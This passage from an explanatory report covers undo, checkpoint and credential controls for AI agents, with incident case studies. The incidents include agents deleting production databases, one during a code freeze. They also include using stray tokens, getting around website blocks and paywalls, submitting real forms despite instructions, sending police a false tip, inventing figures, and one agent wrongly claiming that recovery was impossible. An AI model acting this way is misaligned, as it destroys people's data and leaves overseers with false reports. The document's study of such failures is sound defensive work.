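| A colleague edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

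A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from the colleague's. When both have changed the same line, software can't determine which words to keep, and the agent's mistake stays until a person decides.

Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, stores work as a chain of commits, each a recorded set of changes. One common undo command removes the latest commit from the chain. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

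In a database test, an agent created a table and a colleague then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's work also deleted the colleague's row. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a test that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery. A proper test also has to check that later legitimate work survived.

Individual rows were easier to repair. Waghmare and Sufi saved the old value before the agent changed it, and restored it later only if the row still contained what the agent had written. This worked even if somebody had changed a different row in the meantime, but if they had changed the same row, the command left the newer value in place. For the kettle, the repair would set the status to "delivered" only if it was still "refunded". If the warehouse had since changed it to "collected", somebody would have to look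 at the order.

In this test, the database tool committed each change before it returned an answer to the agent, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel. An administrator who relies on the database's own rollback needs to find out when the agent's tools commit changes.

The experiments used small invented files and databases, and the later edit always came after the agent had finished. They show that restoring an old state can destroy good work, but not how often this would happen in an office. They also didn't test edits made during the restoration, which could cause further problems.

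Compensation was partly a response to this problem. Korth and colleagues wanted to remove one transaction's effects while leaving intact the work of everyone who had since relied on it. That requires some knowledge of what the data means. Because restoring a saved copy doesn't require that knowledge, it is easier to automate, but also more likely to erase something the company wanted to keep.

### Restored agents that pay twice

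Many agent products also save checkpoints of the agent itself, which hold its conversation, its plan and the results so far. After a crash, the agent resumes from the last checkpoint. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse changes in outside systems such as a bank's, so the agent may return to a point before a payment that has already gone through.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent creates a random reference number and makes the payment. A faulty reply from another service then crashes the agent, and the software restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again and Bob gets $1,000.

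Payment services normally catch such repeats because each request includes a unique reference, and the service pays only once per reference. An ordinary program can save its request and resend it unchanged, but an agent's model writes the request again with a new reference, so the service processes it as a separate payment. Setting the model to give its most predictable output doesn't reliably solve this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

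Zheng and colleagues ran the scenario ten times with a simulated bank, and the restored agent paid twice every time. In ten runs without a restoration, it never did. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the test shows how the fault works but doesn't measure how common it is. They also found reports of repeated or leftover effects, including duplicate emails and charges, for all 12 agent frameworks they examined. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

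Their remedy is a log of effects that the agent has already released into the outside world. Software between the agent and its tools records each irreversible call with its details. After a restoration, a separate language model compares any new call with the log:

- If the recipient and amount match and only the reference number or time differs, the software returns the original answer and doesn't pay again.
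- If the recipient or another important detail differs, the software blocks the call and shows the earlier entry. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch of the work.
- If the agent is about to reuse a one-time approval, the software tells it that the approval is spent.

The log has to be separate from whatever the company restores, or the restoration will erase the record of the payment too.

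Zheng and colleagues haven't built this system yet, and they acknowledge that the model making the comparison could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) takes the idea further by testing how five frameworks resume work and providing a working repair of the same general type.

A simpler option for some payments is to have the software around the model build the payment reference from the invoice number, so that the reference is the same before and after a crash. The bank's ordinary check for duplicates would then work, without a language model having to decide whether two requests mean the same thing. This doesn't help with actions that have no number like this, such as an email to a colleague. A company that pays one invoice in two instalments would also need a separate reference for each instalment.

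Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back the error that caused the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs, mostly of agents answering research questions. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The typical fault entered about 18% of the way through the run, and its symptom often appeared much later, so the most recent checkpoint may well contain the fault. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to label the runs, so the exact counts are less certain, but the timing is a good reason to keep several old checkpoints.

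### What current agents offer

Researchers have paid little attention to rollback for agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 offer any form of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information.

The count of 27 is rough. It includes works that restore something in the agent's memory, compensate for a half-finished task, or reverse an effect in the outside world, which is the hardest and rarest kind of rollback. When two people independently labelled a sample of the works, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. Even if the true number were twice as high, rollback would still be rare. None of the 27 works measured how often recovery succeeds or how much data it loses.

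Products are further ahead, at least in their documentation. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined 38 coding agents and other agent products, plus 12 research systems. Of the products, 34 had some documented way to undo the agent's changes to its own work. Hapuarachchi also collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features on real work. Full recovery was described in 19 reports, partial recovery in 54 and failed recovery in 45, and the rest were unclear. Of the 15 reports on rollback, one described a full recovery.

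When a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own unsaved changes to the project, much as in the file experiments. In another case, Kilo Code's undo function reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

These numbers aren't failure rates, because most of the reports come from public lists of software faults, where people rarely report that an undo worked. That bias is less able to explain why none of the 38 products could compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems. Two could clean up after a failed step, but only in their own records. A company using one of these products for the kettle complaint might get its file back, but it would have to build its own way to handle the refund and the email.

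Keeping records of what the agent did had the best results. Of 25 reports involving such records, seven described a full recovery and none described an outright failure, because people could use the records to find and repair the problem. A company with limited time might do better to improve its logs before buying an elaborate undo feature.

### Thousands of changes before anyone looks

Staff already have most of these tools. An employee who overwrites a spreadsheet can restore yesterday's copy from its version history. When a technician changes a server, the change record should describe how to reverse it. If both fail, staff can restore last night's backup. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that rollback already exists in some fields and that agents may create much more demand for it.

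The tools work for Dana partly because she makes perhaps a few dozen changes a day. Her colleagues may notice a mistake within hours, and she can tell them what she was trying to do. Backups are mostly for disasters, since she can correct ordinary errors by hand.

Suppose an agent wrongly changes 5,000 customer records overnight, and staff or other programs then change a random 2% of those records each day. The share they have changed at least once after d days is 1 − 0.98^d.

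| When the company notices | Records with later changes |
|---|---|
| After 1 day | 100 |
| After 7 days | About 660 |
| After 30 days | About 2,270 |

Software can safely reverse the agent's changes to records that nobody has touched since. A person may have to check the others, which would take 22 hours for 660 records at two minutes each. This would take a little over three hours if the company noticed the problem after one day. Restoring the backup would be quick, but it would erase everyone's work since the backup was made, including changes to records that the agent never touched.

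The company also has to identify the 5,000 changes it needs to reverse. If each instance has its own identity, the company can list everything instance 37 did and reverse it in order, provided the log also contains the old value of each record. The company can't ask the instance what it meant to do, as it could ask Dana, so it has to rely on the log alone.

Version histories may need larger limits too. A system that keeps the last 100 versions of a file may hold months of Dana's edits, but an agent that saves every ten seconds would push out the last human version in about 17 minutes.

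Mistakes also spread faster between agents than between people. Suppose one instance enters a wrong price, a second uses it to produce invoices and a third emails them to customers. Staff might take two days to do this, and several people who know the usual price would see it along the way. Agents could finish within a minute, and correcting the price afterwards would not correct the invoices. Compensation would have to cover every action that relied on the price, so the log would need to record what each instance read as well as what it changed.

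Vanlightly suggests that recovery may have to rely on people or on systems outside the agent, even though the agent is fast and already has the necessary access. In one case Vanlightly describes, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in the folder that had never existed. For the 5,000 records, a simple script that reads the log would be a better choice than the instance that made the mistake.

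Easy recovery may also make people less careful. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* says that users may monitor their agents less closely if somebody else bears the cost of reversing mistakes, and suggests having them pay insurance premiums or a share of the cost. Inside a company, the department that runs the agent could pay for the hours that others spend on repairs.

For large jobs, the company can often go back to the first method and keep the changes from taking effect until they have been checked. The agent makes all 5,000 changes in a separate copy, and a person or a fixed rule checks the totals and a sample of the records. The company then applies the changes to the live database, skipping any record that somebody has edited in the meantime. This needs extra storage and delays the work. The delay matters little for an overnight job that nobody needs before nine in the morning, but it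 makes the method unsuitable when a customer is waiting for an answer.

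## What triggers a rollback and who controls it

Saved copies and logs make a rollback possible, but a person or a program still has to start it. In the kettle case, a supervisor happened to notice the wrong order after an hour. Many products save copies automatically but still depend on someone happening to notice a problem and starting the rollback. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, an agent called Hermes can save a project's files just before it edits or deletes any of them, but it restores them only when the user types a command. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Cline, a coding agent. It also cites a survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did, so the need for rollback is common.

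A rollback is fully automatic only if software checks the result after each batch of actions, applies a rule for keeping or reversing the batch, and carries out any reversal. The check is usually the hardest part. Software can easily react when a command returns an error, but the kettle refund produced no error, and neither would 5,000 neatly formatted wrong addresses. WSO2, a software company, concedes that its own recovery method would not start if, for example, an agent planned a poor travel itinerary without causing an error.

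### Keeping a change only if things are no worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, automated the check, the rule and the reversal for a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. Cloud services suit this approach because they already produce constant data about their own health. STRATUS combines some of these data into a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

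The weights are positive numbers that reflect how much each kind of problem matters. With weights of 1, 3 and 5, a service with four alerts, two broken commitments and one unhealthy machine scores 15. A complete outage counts as infinitely severe.

STRATUS records the score and then runs a batch of up to 20 commands. It keeps the batch if the score is no higher than before, and otherwise reverses the whole batch. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the score is 15 when STRATUS stops a service to update it. The score rises to 22 while the service is down and falls to 11 once it is running again, so STRATUS keeps the update. A check after every command would have reversed this update when the score reached 22. In another example, the update is faulty and the score ends at 30, so STRATUS reverses the batch and the score returns to 15.

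To reverse a batch, STRATUS uses an undo stack, a list from which the newest entry comes off first. Each entry contains a command and the earlier state of whatever the command changed. If STRATUS had raised a memory limit from one gigabyte to two and then to four, the limit would go back to two and then to one. A separate undo process works through the stack mechanically, without a language model choosing what to reverse. STRATUS refuses commands it couldn't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Only one of its agents can make changes at a time.

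Each batch therefore either leaves the score no higher or has no lasting effect, so the score can't end up above its starting point. Chen and colleagues prove this assuming that the undo is exact and that no other agent makes changes in the meantime. They accept that an exact undo is still difficult in practice, especially when a change reaches outside systems. The proof also covers only the state between batches. Customers would still notice that the service was down while the score was 22.

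The table shows how often STRATUS repaired the fault in two sets of simulated problems, with and without its undo process. All the STRATUS results come from runs with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the differences between versions of STRATUS are more informative than the success rates.

| System | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS with undo and repeated attempts | 69.2% | 50% |
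| STRATUS with repeated attempts but no undo | 23.1% | 50% |
| STRATUS with one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best other agent with the same model | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, repeated attempts helped little without undo, because each one started from the mess the last had left. With undo, STRATUS solved nine problems instead of three. On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of those problems, restarting part of the service cleared the alert because the restart removed the artificial fault. A real configuration error would usually remain after a restart.

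That result also shows that STRATUS can only act on problems that its score includes. If a batch clears an alert and also disables last night's backup, the score falls and STRATUS keeps both changes. Chen and colleagues argue that undo still protects against side effects that raise no alert, but this is true only of failed attempts, which STRATUS reverses completely.

The evidence also comes from simulations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a review from November 2026, found several agents for cloud operations in everyday use, but noted that every report of this use comes from the company that built the agent.

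Most office work has no equivalent of the severity score. The refund for the kettle went to a real customer, the accounts balanced and no machine failed, so a rule like the one in STRATUS would not have rolled it back. The company could build a narrower check, such as comparing the customer number in the complaint with the one on the refunded order. But the company would need a different check for each kind of task and would have to think of each one beforehand.

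### Letting the agent turn back

An agent can also start a rollback itself and choose how far back to go, as in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The software saves the agent's files and conversation before each decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks one of these checkpoints and writes a summary of what went wrong. The software restores the files and conversation, then adds the summary so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

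In one test, an agent repaired a software library, then ran a catalogue program with the wrong setting and overwrote six files it was supposed to preserve. It rolled back to just before it ran the program, which kept the repairs, and used the right setting. Another agent, which could only continue, never recovered the original files. A third, which had to start again each time, also lost the repairs and failed on all 26 new attempts.

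On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% without AgentRewind and 87.8% with it. With AgentRewind but no summary, the agent completed 51.2%, less than without AgentRewind. When AgentRewind restored the conversation but not the files, the agent completed 43.9%.

Wu and colleagues explain why an agent's files and memory need to match. Suppose an agent removes malware from a project, scans the project and records that it is clean. If somebody then restores the older files but not the agent's memory, the agent may release the infected version as safe. Cline lets users restore files and task history separately, so this mismatch is easy to create.

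*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent less control. In its method, rollback-induced reflection, the agent can only request a rollback, and a reviewer, which is a separate call to the same language model, decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also inspects the work on a schedule, in case the agent hasn't noticed a problem. It gives each inspection an urgency u between 0 and 1, and the next inspection follows after 4 + (1 − u) × 4 steps, which ranges from four steps for the most urgent cases to eight for the least. If the reviewer approves a rollback, the software looks for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent, to save as much good work as possible.

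The agent's memory is stored outside the checkpoints, so it survives the rollback. It contains the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. By design, it leaves out the agent's current situation. If the agent took a key from a drawer before the rollback, its memory should record where the key was, but not that the agent still has it.

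Yu and colleagues tested different triggers on simulated science experiments, using the model DeepSeek-V3. The agent succeeded in 67.9% of tasks with no recovery method, 73.4% when only its own requests led to a review, and 76.8% when the scheduled inspections were added. Adding inspections at fixed intervals instead gave 69.0%, less than requests alone. The timing of inspections seems to matter at least as much as who can ask for one.

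Both methods help an agent that is failing at its task, which is a different problem from an agent succeeding at something harmful. The refund agent believed it had finished, so it would have had no reason to roll back. Vanlightly asks how an agent could know that it has lost track of the real state of the world. Zhuang and colleagues' agents had a checking program that reported the first missed requirement after each submission. A reviewer can catch some errors the agent overlooks, but hidden instructions that deceive the agent may also deceive another copy of its model. A summary of the failed attempt that survives the rollback could also carry those instructions into the next attempt. Neither group tested for this.

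An outside check should therefore be able to start a rollback without the agent's agreement. The check should also protect other people's work. *DART* (2026) proposes an explicit test before any rollback to confirm that it will preserve whatever later steps have already committed.

### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose the company runs its agents 10,000 times a day and ten of those runs are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it catches 9.5 harmful runs and flags 99.9 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its roughly 109 alarms are correct. The share is this low because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, so even a 1% error rate produces many false alarms.

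Catching every harmful run would hardly change that share. Flagging fewer harmless ones would change it a great deal:

| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Alarms a day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

The company might still want to reverse all 109 runs automatically. With the original detector, it would reverse about 10.5 harmless runs for each harmful one. If repeating a run costs £1, the policy pays for itself when reversing a harmful run prevents more than £10.50 of damage on average. That cost is plausible for a short job, since running STRATUS cost $0.88 on a typical AIOpsLab problem and $6.11 on a typical ITBench one.

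The same policy would be much harder to justify for staff. If Dana's day of work costs £200 to repeat, reversing a harmful day has to prevent more than £2,100 of damage for the policy to be worthwhile. With a 1% error rate, each honest employee would also lose about two days' work in a year of 220 working days. An agent can start again at once and has no goodwill to lose, but Dana would have to phone the same suppliers again and explain why, and she would reasonably resent being treated as a suspect.

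This difference supports miclchen's argument about monitoring in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* If a company can hold or reverse an agent's actions, its detector doesn't have to catch every harmful action immediately, because a later review can catch what it missed. The company can also use a more sensitive detector, since most of its mistakes only mean repeating a run. The company still needs the later review, because the detector in the example misses one harmful run every two days.

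A company can repeat a run without much harm only if the run stayed inside systems that the company can restore. If a wrongly flagged run had already emailed 50 customers, repeating it could send them all a second email. The new run may also turn out differently, so the company may need more than one attempt to get back a good result it threw away. Zhuang and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and method three times, and all three runs ended with the same verdict in only 74.7% of cases.

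Frequent rollbacks can also make an agent less likely to succeed. In Yu and colleagues' science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, an older recovery method rolled back about three times per task and succeeded in 53.5% of tasks, compared with 67.9% without any recovery. With a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, the older method did slightly better than no recovery, so the harm depends on the model.

One remedy is to make the rollback reversible. Hermes saves the current files before it restores old ones, so a user can reverse the restoration. The company could likewise save the results of every flagged run before rolling it back, and keep them for a week. If a person then finds that the alarm was false, the company can restore the original work, provided nobody has changed the same records since.

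Unless the user chooses a full restore, Hermes also skips any file that a person has edited since the agent last wrote it. An automatic system should have at least this much protection, since nobody is there to read a warning before the rollback starts.

### Who holds the backups

Suppose an agent with permission to tidy up old files deletes a customer database and then the folder with its backups. Its permissions allow both deletions, which together leave the company with no copy to restore. A misunderstanding could cause this, even without an attacker. The company can prevent it by giving the agent no credential that can change or delete backups. A separate backup service reads the database and stores copies under its own account, which the agent can't access.

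Hermes's default arrangement is weaker because it stores its checkpoints in the user's home directory, on the same computer as the project. An agent that can run any command as that user could normally delete the checkpoints too. This is probably fine for correcting a bad edit, but the company would need a copy elsewhere to protect against a badly mistaken or deceived agent.

Products from other vendors can store backup copies separately from the agent. IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) reports that Rubrik, a data security company, sells a "rewind" feature that takes snapshots of the files, databases and code that agents can change.

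Logs need the same separation. An undo process can reverse only the changes recorded in the log, so an agent that can edit the log can make a change permanent by deleting its entry. The software around the agent should add entries as the agent works, and nothing on the agent's side should be able to alter them afterwards. Employers already have different staff administer access and look after the audit log, for much the same reason.

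Permission to restore data also needs limits. Someone who can return the whole customer database to last Monday can destroy a week of other people's work with one command. STRATUS gives its detection and diagnosis agents read-only access and lets the undo process restore only what a recorded batch has changed. A company could follow this pattern for small reversals and require a named person to start a full restoration.

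The company has to cut off the agent's access before restoring anything. Otherwise the agent may keep changing records during the rollback, or repeat the same changes afterwards. Stopping the instance may not be enough if somebody has copied its token, so the company also has to remove the token's permissions or wait for the token to expire.

Restoring an agent's own state can also restore its old authority. Zheng and colleagues found that a restored agent could reuse a one-time approval if the server checked only the signature, but not if it kept a record of used approvals. The safest course is to repair the data, then start a new instance with new credentials.

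### Putting an earlier agent back

Undoing what an agent did is different from returning the agent to an earlier version. Suppose somebody changes the refund agent's instructions on Tuesday, and by Thursday it has paid 300 refunds to the wrong people. Going back to Monday's instructions stops further mistakes but doesn't recover the money already paid. If the company recovers the money but keeps Tuesday's instructions, the agent will keep making the same mistakes.

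Products often cover only one kind of reversal. In Hermes, one command removes recent turns from the conversation without changing files, and a different command restores the files. DigitalOcean's *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents* describes the other kind, in which a person compares two versions of an agent, including their instructions, search rules and document collections, and restores the older one. This doesn't work if somebody has since deleted the older version's documents, so a company has to keep everything a version depends on.

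An agent's saved memory can also remain after a rollback. If the refund agent noted on Wednesday that small refunds need no order check, it may keep following that note under Monday's instructions. The company would have to review the notes made since Monday, or restore Monday's memory too and lose anything useful the agent had learned since.

The best-known reversal of this kind involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which millions of people were using. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that the company finished releasing on Friday 25 April 2025. The update made the model's responses too focused on pleasing users, including by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they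 changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

People made these decisions, and the automatic measures available at the time would have been a poor basis for making them. OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. A rule like the one in STRATUS, applied to those test results and user reactions, would have kept the update. User approval was part of the problem, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

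Restoring the old model changed only future answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the updated model had endorsed harmful statements. Users had already read those answers, and the rollback could not undo anything they had done as a result, such as sending an angry email to their boss. OpenAI promised better tests and clearer announcements of future updates, but described no effort to find or correct the bad advice the model had already given.

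A company that withdraws a faulty version of its own agent can list everything that version did, provided that its log records which version took each action. It can then reverse the actions that can still be undone and contact the people affected by the rest.

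## What the three controls would have changed in real incidents

An organisation choosing between these controls can ask the same questions about any past incident: which credential the actor used, how long that credential stayed valid, what it permitted, whether anyone could identify the actor, how fast the damage happened and what was recovered. Any claim about whether a control would have changed the outcome is an inference, because each incident happened only once and without that control.

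One of five well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 was a theft by an outsider. In two others, a coding agent deleted a customer's database, and in the remaining two, agents went past limits on other people's websites.

### Ten days with stolen tokens

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for sales and leads. Customers connect it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers, and Drift holds OAuth tokens for that connection. In August 2025 a thief used stolen copies of those tokens to count the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in customers' Salesforce systems and export data in bulk. The thief then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the activity from 8 August to at least 18 August.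 CyberScoop quotes Austin Larsen, a Google analyst, as saying that over 700 organisations were potentially affected. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

Some of the thief's requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, so the tokens evidently worked from anywhere, as bearer tokens do. Larsen and colleagues don't say how long the tokens were valid. Ten days of access suggests they lasted at least that long, or the thief could get new ones. If the thief held refresh tokens, limiting access tokens to an hour would have changed little. Refresh tokens that expired would have shortened the theft, but every customer would have had to reconnect Drift regularly. Sender-constrained tokens look like the better remedy, if the thief couldn't take the private keys from the same place.

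Expiry would probably have helped more with the credentials inside the exported records. The AWS keys the thief looked for were long-term. If an employee pasted such a key into a support case in March, it would still work in August unless somebody had replaced it. A one-hour credential would have expired long before then. Short-lived credentials in the victims' other systems could have defeated much of the campaign, since Larsen and colleagues judge that its main purpose was to collect credentials.

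Per-instance permissions would have limited the loss only under some conditions. If every chat had its own token for one contact's record, a thief who copied one token would have got one record. But this thief had tokens belonging to many customers, and someone who can reach a vendor's token store may also be able to request new tokens. Limiting what each customer's connection could do, for example by blocking bulk exports and access to support cases, would have been more dependable.

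A smaller part of the same attack supports this. On 9 August, the thief used tokens for Drift's email feature. The tokens gave access only to the Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift, not to other mailboxes in the same company.

The thief deleted the query jobs to hide the exports, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues tell customers to check the logs for unusual activity by the account that Drift used, and to compare network addresses and software names with a published list. Investigators needed that list because the thief was using Drift's identity. Rollback would have had no effect, since the thief copied the records and left the originals in place.

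### A restore that the agent called impossible

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent in a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent still deleted the production database, the live one the software was using.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that every version of this database was gone. Lemkin later said, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the agent was wrong and the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know what recovery options existed. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes.

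Rollback did limit the harm here, but the agent's answer could easily have stopped Lemkin from using it. A user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand, and the new entries would have complicated any later restore. Checking the backup tool directly is safer than asking the agent that caused the damage.

According to the same description, Replit's rollback also returns the conversation with the agent to its earlier state. This keeps the agent's memory consistent with the data, but it could also remove the agent's messages about the deletion. Anyone who wants to investigate should save a copy of the conversation before rolling back.

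A shorter credential lifetime would not have affected the deletion, because the agent was in the middle of its work and needed working access. Lemkin gave the code freeze as an instruction, and the agent's access to the database evidently stayed the same. With just-in-time access, declaring a freeze would have removed the agent's write permission, and the deletion would have failed regardless of how the agent interpreted the instruction.

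Narrower permissions would almost certainly have prevented the Replit incident. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and said this should never be possible. According to NDTV, Masad said the team was separating development and production databases and building a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. He also said that users can restore a backup with one click. The permissions didn't have to differ between instances, because the problem was one agent's access to the wrong database, and there was no doubt which agent it was.

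### Nine seconds with somebody else's token

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the production database and all the backups stored on the same volume. Particle's *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* adds that the deletion took a single request and nine seconds, after the agent found a token with blanket access to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

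The token was created to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular actions, so this one could also be used to delete databases. Railway delays deletions made through its dashboard, but the agent's request took effect immediately, without confirmation.

Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST had warned that an agent could find an orphaned credential and use it to gain further access, as happened here. Expiry would probably have prevented the deletion. A token with a one-hour lifetime would have been useless when the agent found it, unless somebody had issued it within the previous hour. Most arguments for expiry omit this benefit because they focus on theft, whereas here the company's own agent picked up the credential. Expiry would not have helped if the agent had been supposed to have the token, because the deletion took nine seconds, far less than any token lifetime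 in common use.

In a similar case disclosed by OpenAI, one of its internal models was looking for revenue figures in May 2026 and tried API keys that developers had left in public code. One worked, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. It gave the model some metadata but not the figures, which the model then invented. OpenAI discovered the incident ten days later. If the key had expired, the model would have got nothing from it, but the model might still have invented the figures.

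Giving the PocketOS agent its own narrow credential would not have been enough to prevent the deletion, because the agent used a different one. Either every credential the agent can reach must be limited, or the machine must hold none besides the agent's own. A gateway like Kodathala's keeps the real keys on another machine, so the agent would have had no other token to find, and separate permissions would then have prevented the deletion.

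Crane could identify the agent and had its written admission. A company where several agents and employees share one token would have more trouble identifying who sent a request from the token alone. An agent's own account is also weak evidence, as Lemkin's experience shows.

PocketOS had to restore from a three-month-old backup, and lost reservations and customer signups that its customers needed to operate that weekend. Railway later restored the missing data from disaster backups at another site. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours. Rollback limited the harm only because the token could not access some copies. If PocketOS had kept its own recent copy under a separate account, the outage might have been considerably shorter.

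### An agent without an account

On 18 June 2026 an internal OpenAI model reached non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI was testing the model by having it research public spending on medicines, which took it to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Anyone can download data from the portal anonymously, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the model got around repeated blocks.

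The model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had read patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, but investigators had not confirmed this by late September.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* noted that the technical details of how the agent got in were not public. The anonymous access suggests that the agent used no credential. If so, shorter credential lifetimes would not have affected the breach. They could have mattered if the agent found a working credential along the way.

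Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could hardly have given this instance its own permissions, because the portal could not distinguish it from other anonymous visitors. OpenAI could have limited the instance from its side, but a list of approved websites would probably not have prevented the breach, since a government statistics portal is an obvious place to look up spending on medicines. A limit on refusals looks more promising. Suresh and Gao's AgentCap isolates an agent after three refused or abnormal calls. If OpenAI's software had counted the portal's blocks in the same way, it might have stopped the model before it reached the files. Such a rule would also interrupt some harmless research, because websites refuse requests for ordinary reasons such as broken links.

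OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of its models' behaviour. It took another 30 days to email the agency's public mailbox, which staff opened once a day. OpenAI explained the delay by saying it was validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government hadn't noticed the breach itself, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

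A separate identity for each instance would have helped OpenAI find the right run once someone looked, but 54 days passed before anyone did. If the agent had also identified itself to the portal, the agency could have traced it to OpenAI in June, provided the agency had noticed the breach.

Rollback would not have affected what the model read. If the investigators confirm that it wrote files, Services Australia can delete them or rebuild the server from a clean copy. The agency would need OpenAI's log to find them all, because that log is the best record of what the agent did. Inside one company, the same administrator might have access to both the log and the server.

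### Real forms and a false tip

The last group of cases caused less harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: Claude models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a token or a fee, and got around limits in one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

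Credentials mattered mainly in the cases about paid data. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two in which Claude Mythos 5 used tokens that the websites gave to any visitor. Shorter-lived tokens would not have changed the outcome, because the next visitor would have received a new one. The tokens permitted more than the public pages needed. Narrower permissions would have prevented the access, but only the websites' owners could have set them. The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) reports Anthropic's later statement that Claude had bypassed a paywall around Georgia's aggregate voter counts. Claude didn't change any voting records or reach the registration system.

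Of the three controls, permissions would have helped most with the mistaken form submissions. In one test, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The model could reach both the practice form and the real one, much as Replit's agent could reach both the development and production databases. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A gateway that blocked submissions to outside websites would have prevented both mistakes, even if the model misjudged which page came last.

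Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July, while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention forms, and a list of forbidden actions permits anything it leaves out. If Anthropic had instead listed what the instance could do, such as reading pages, it could not have sent the tip.

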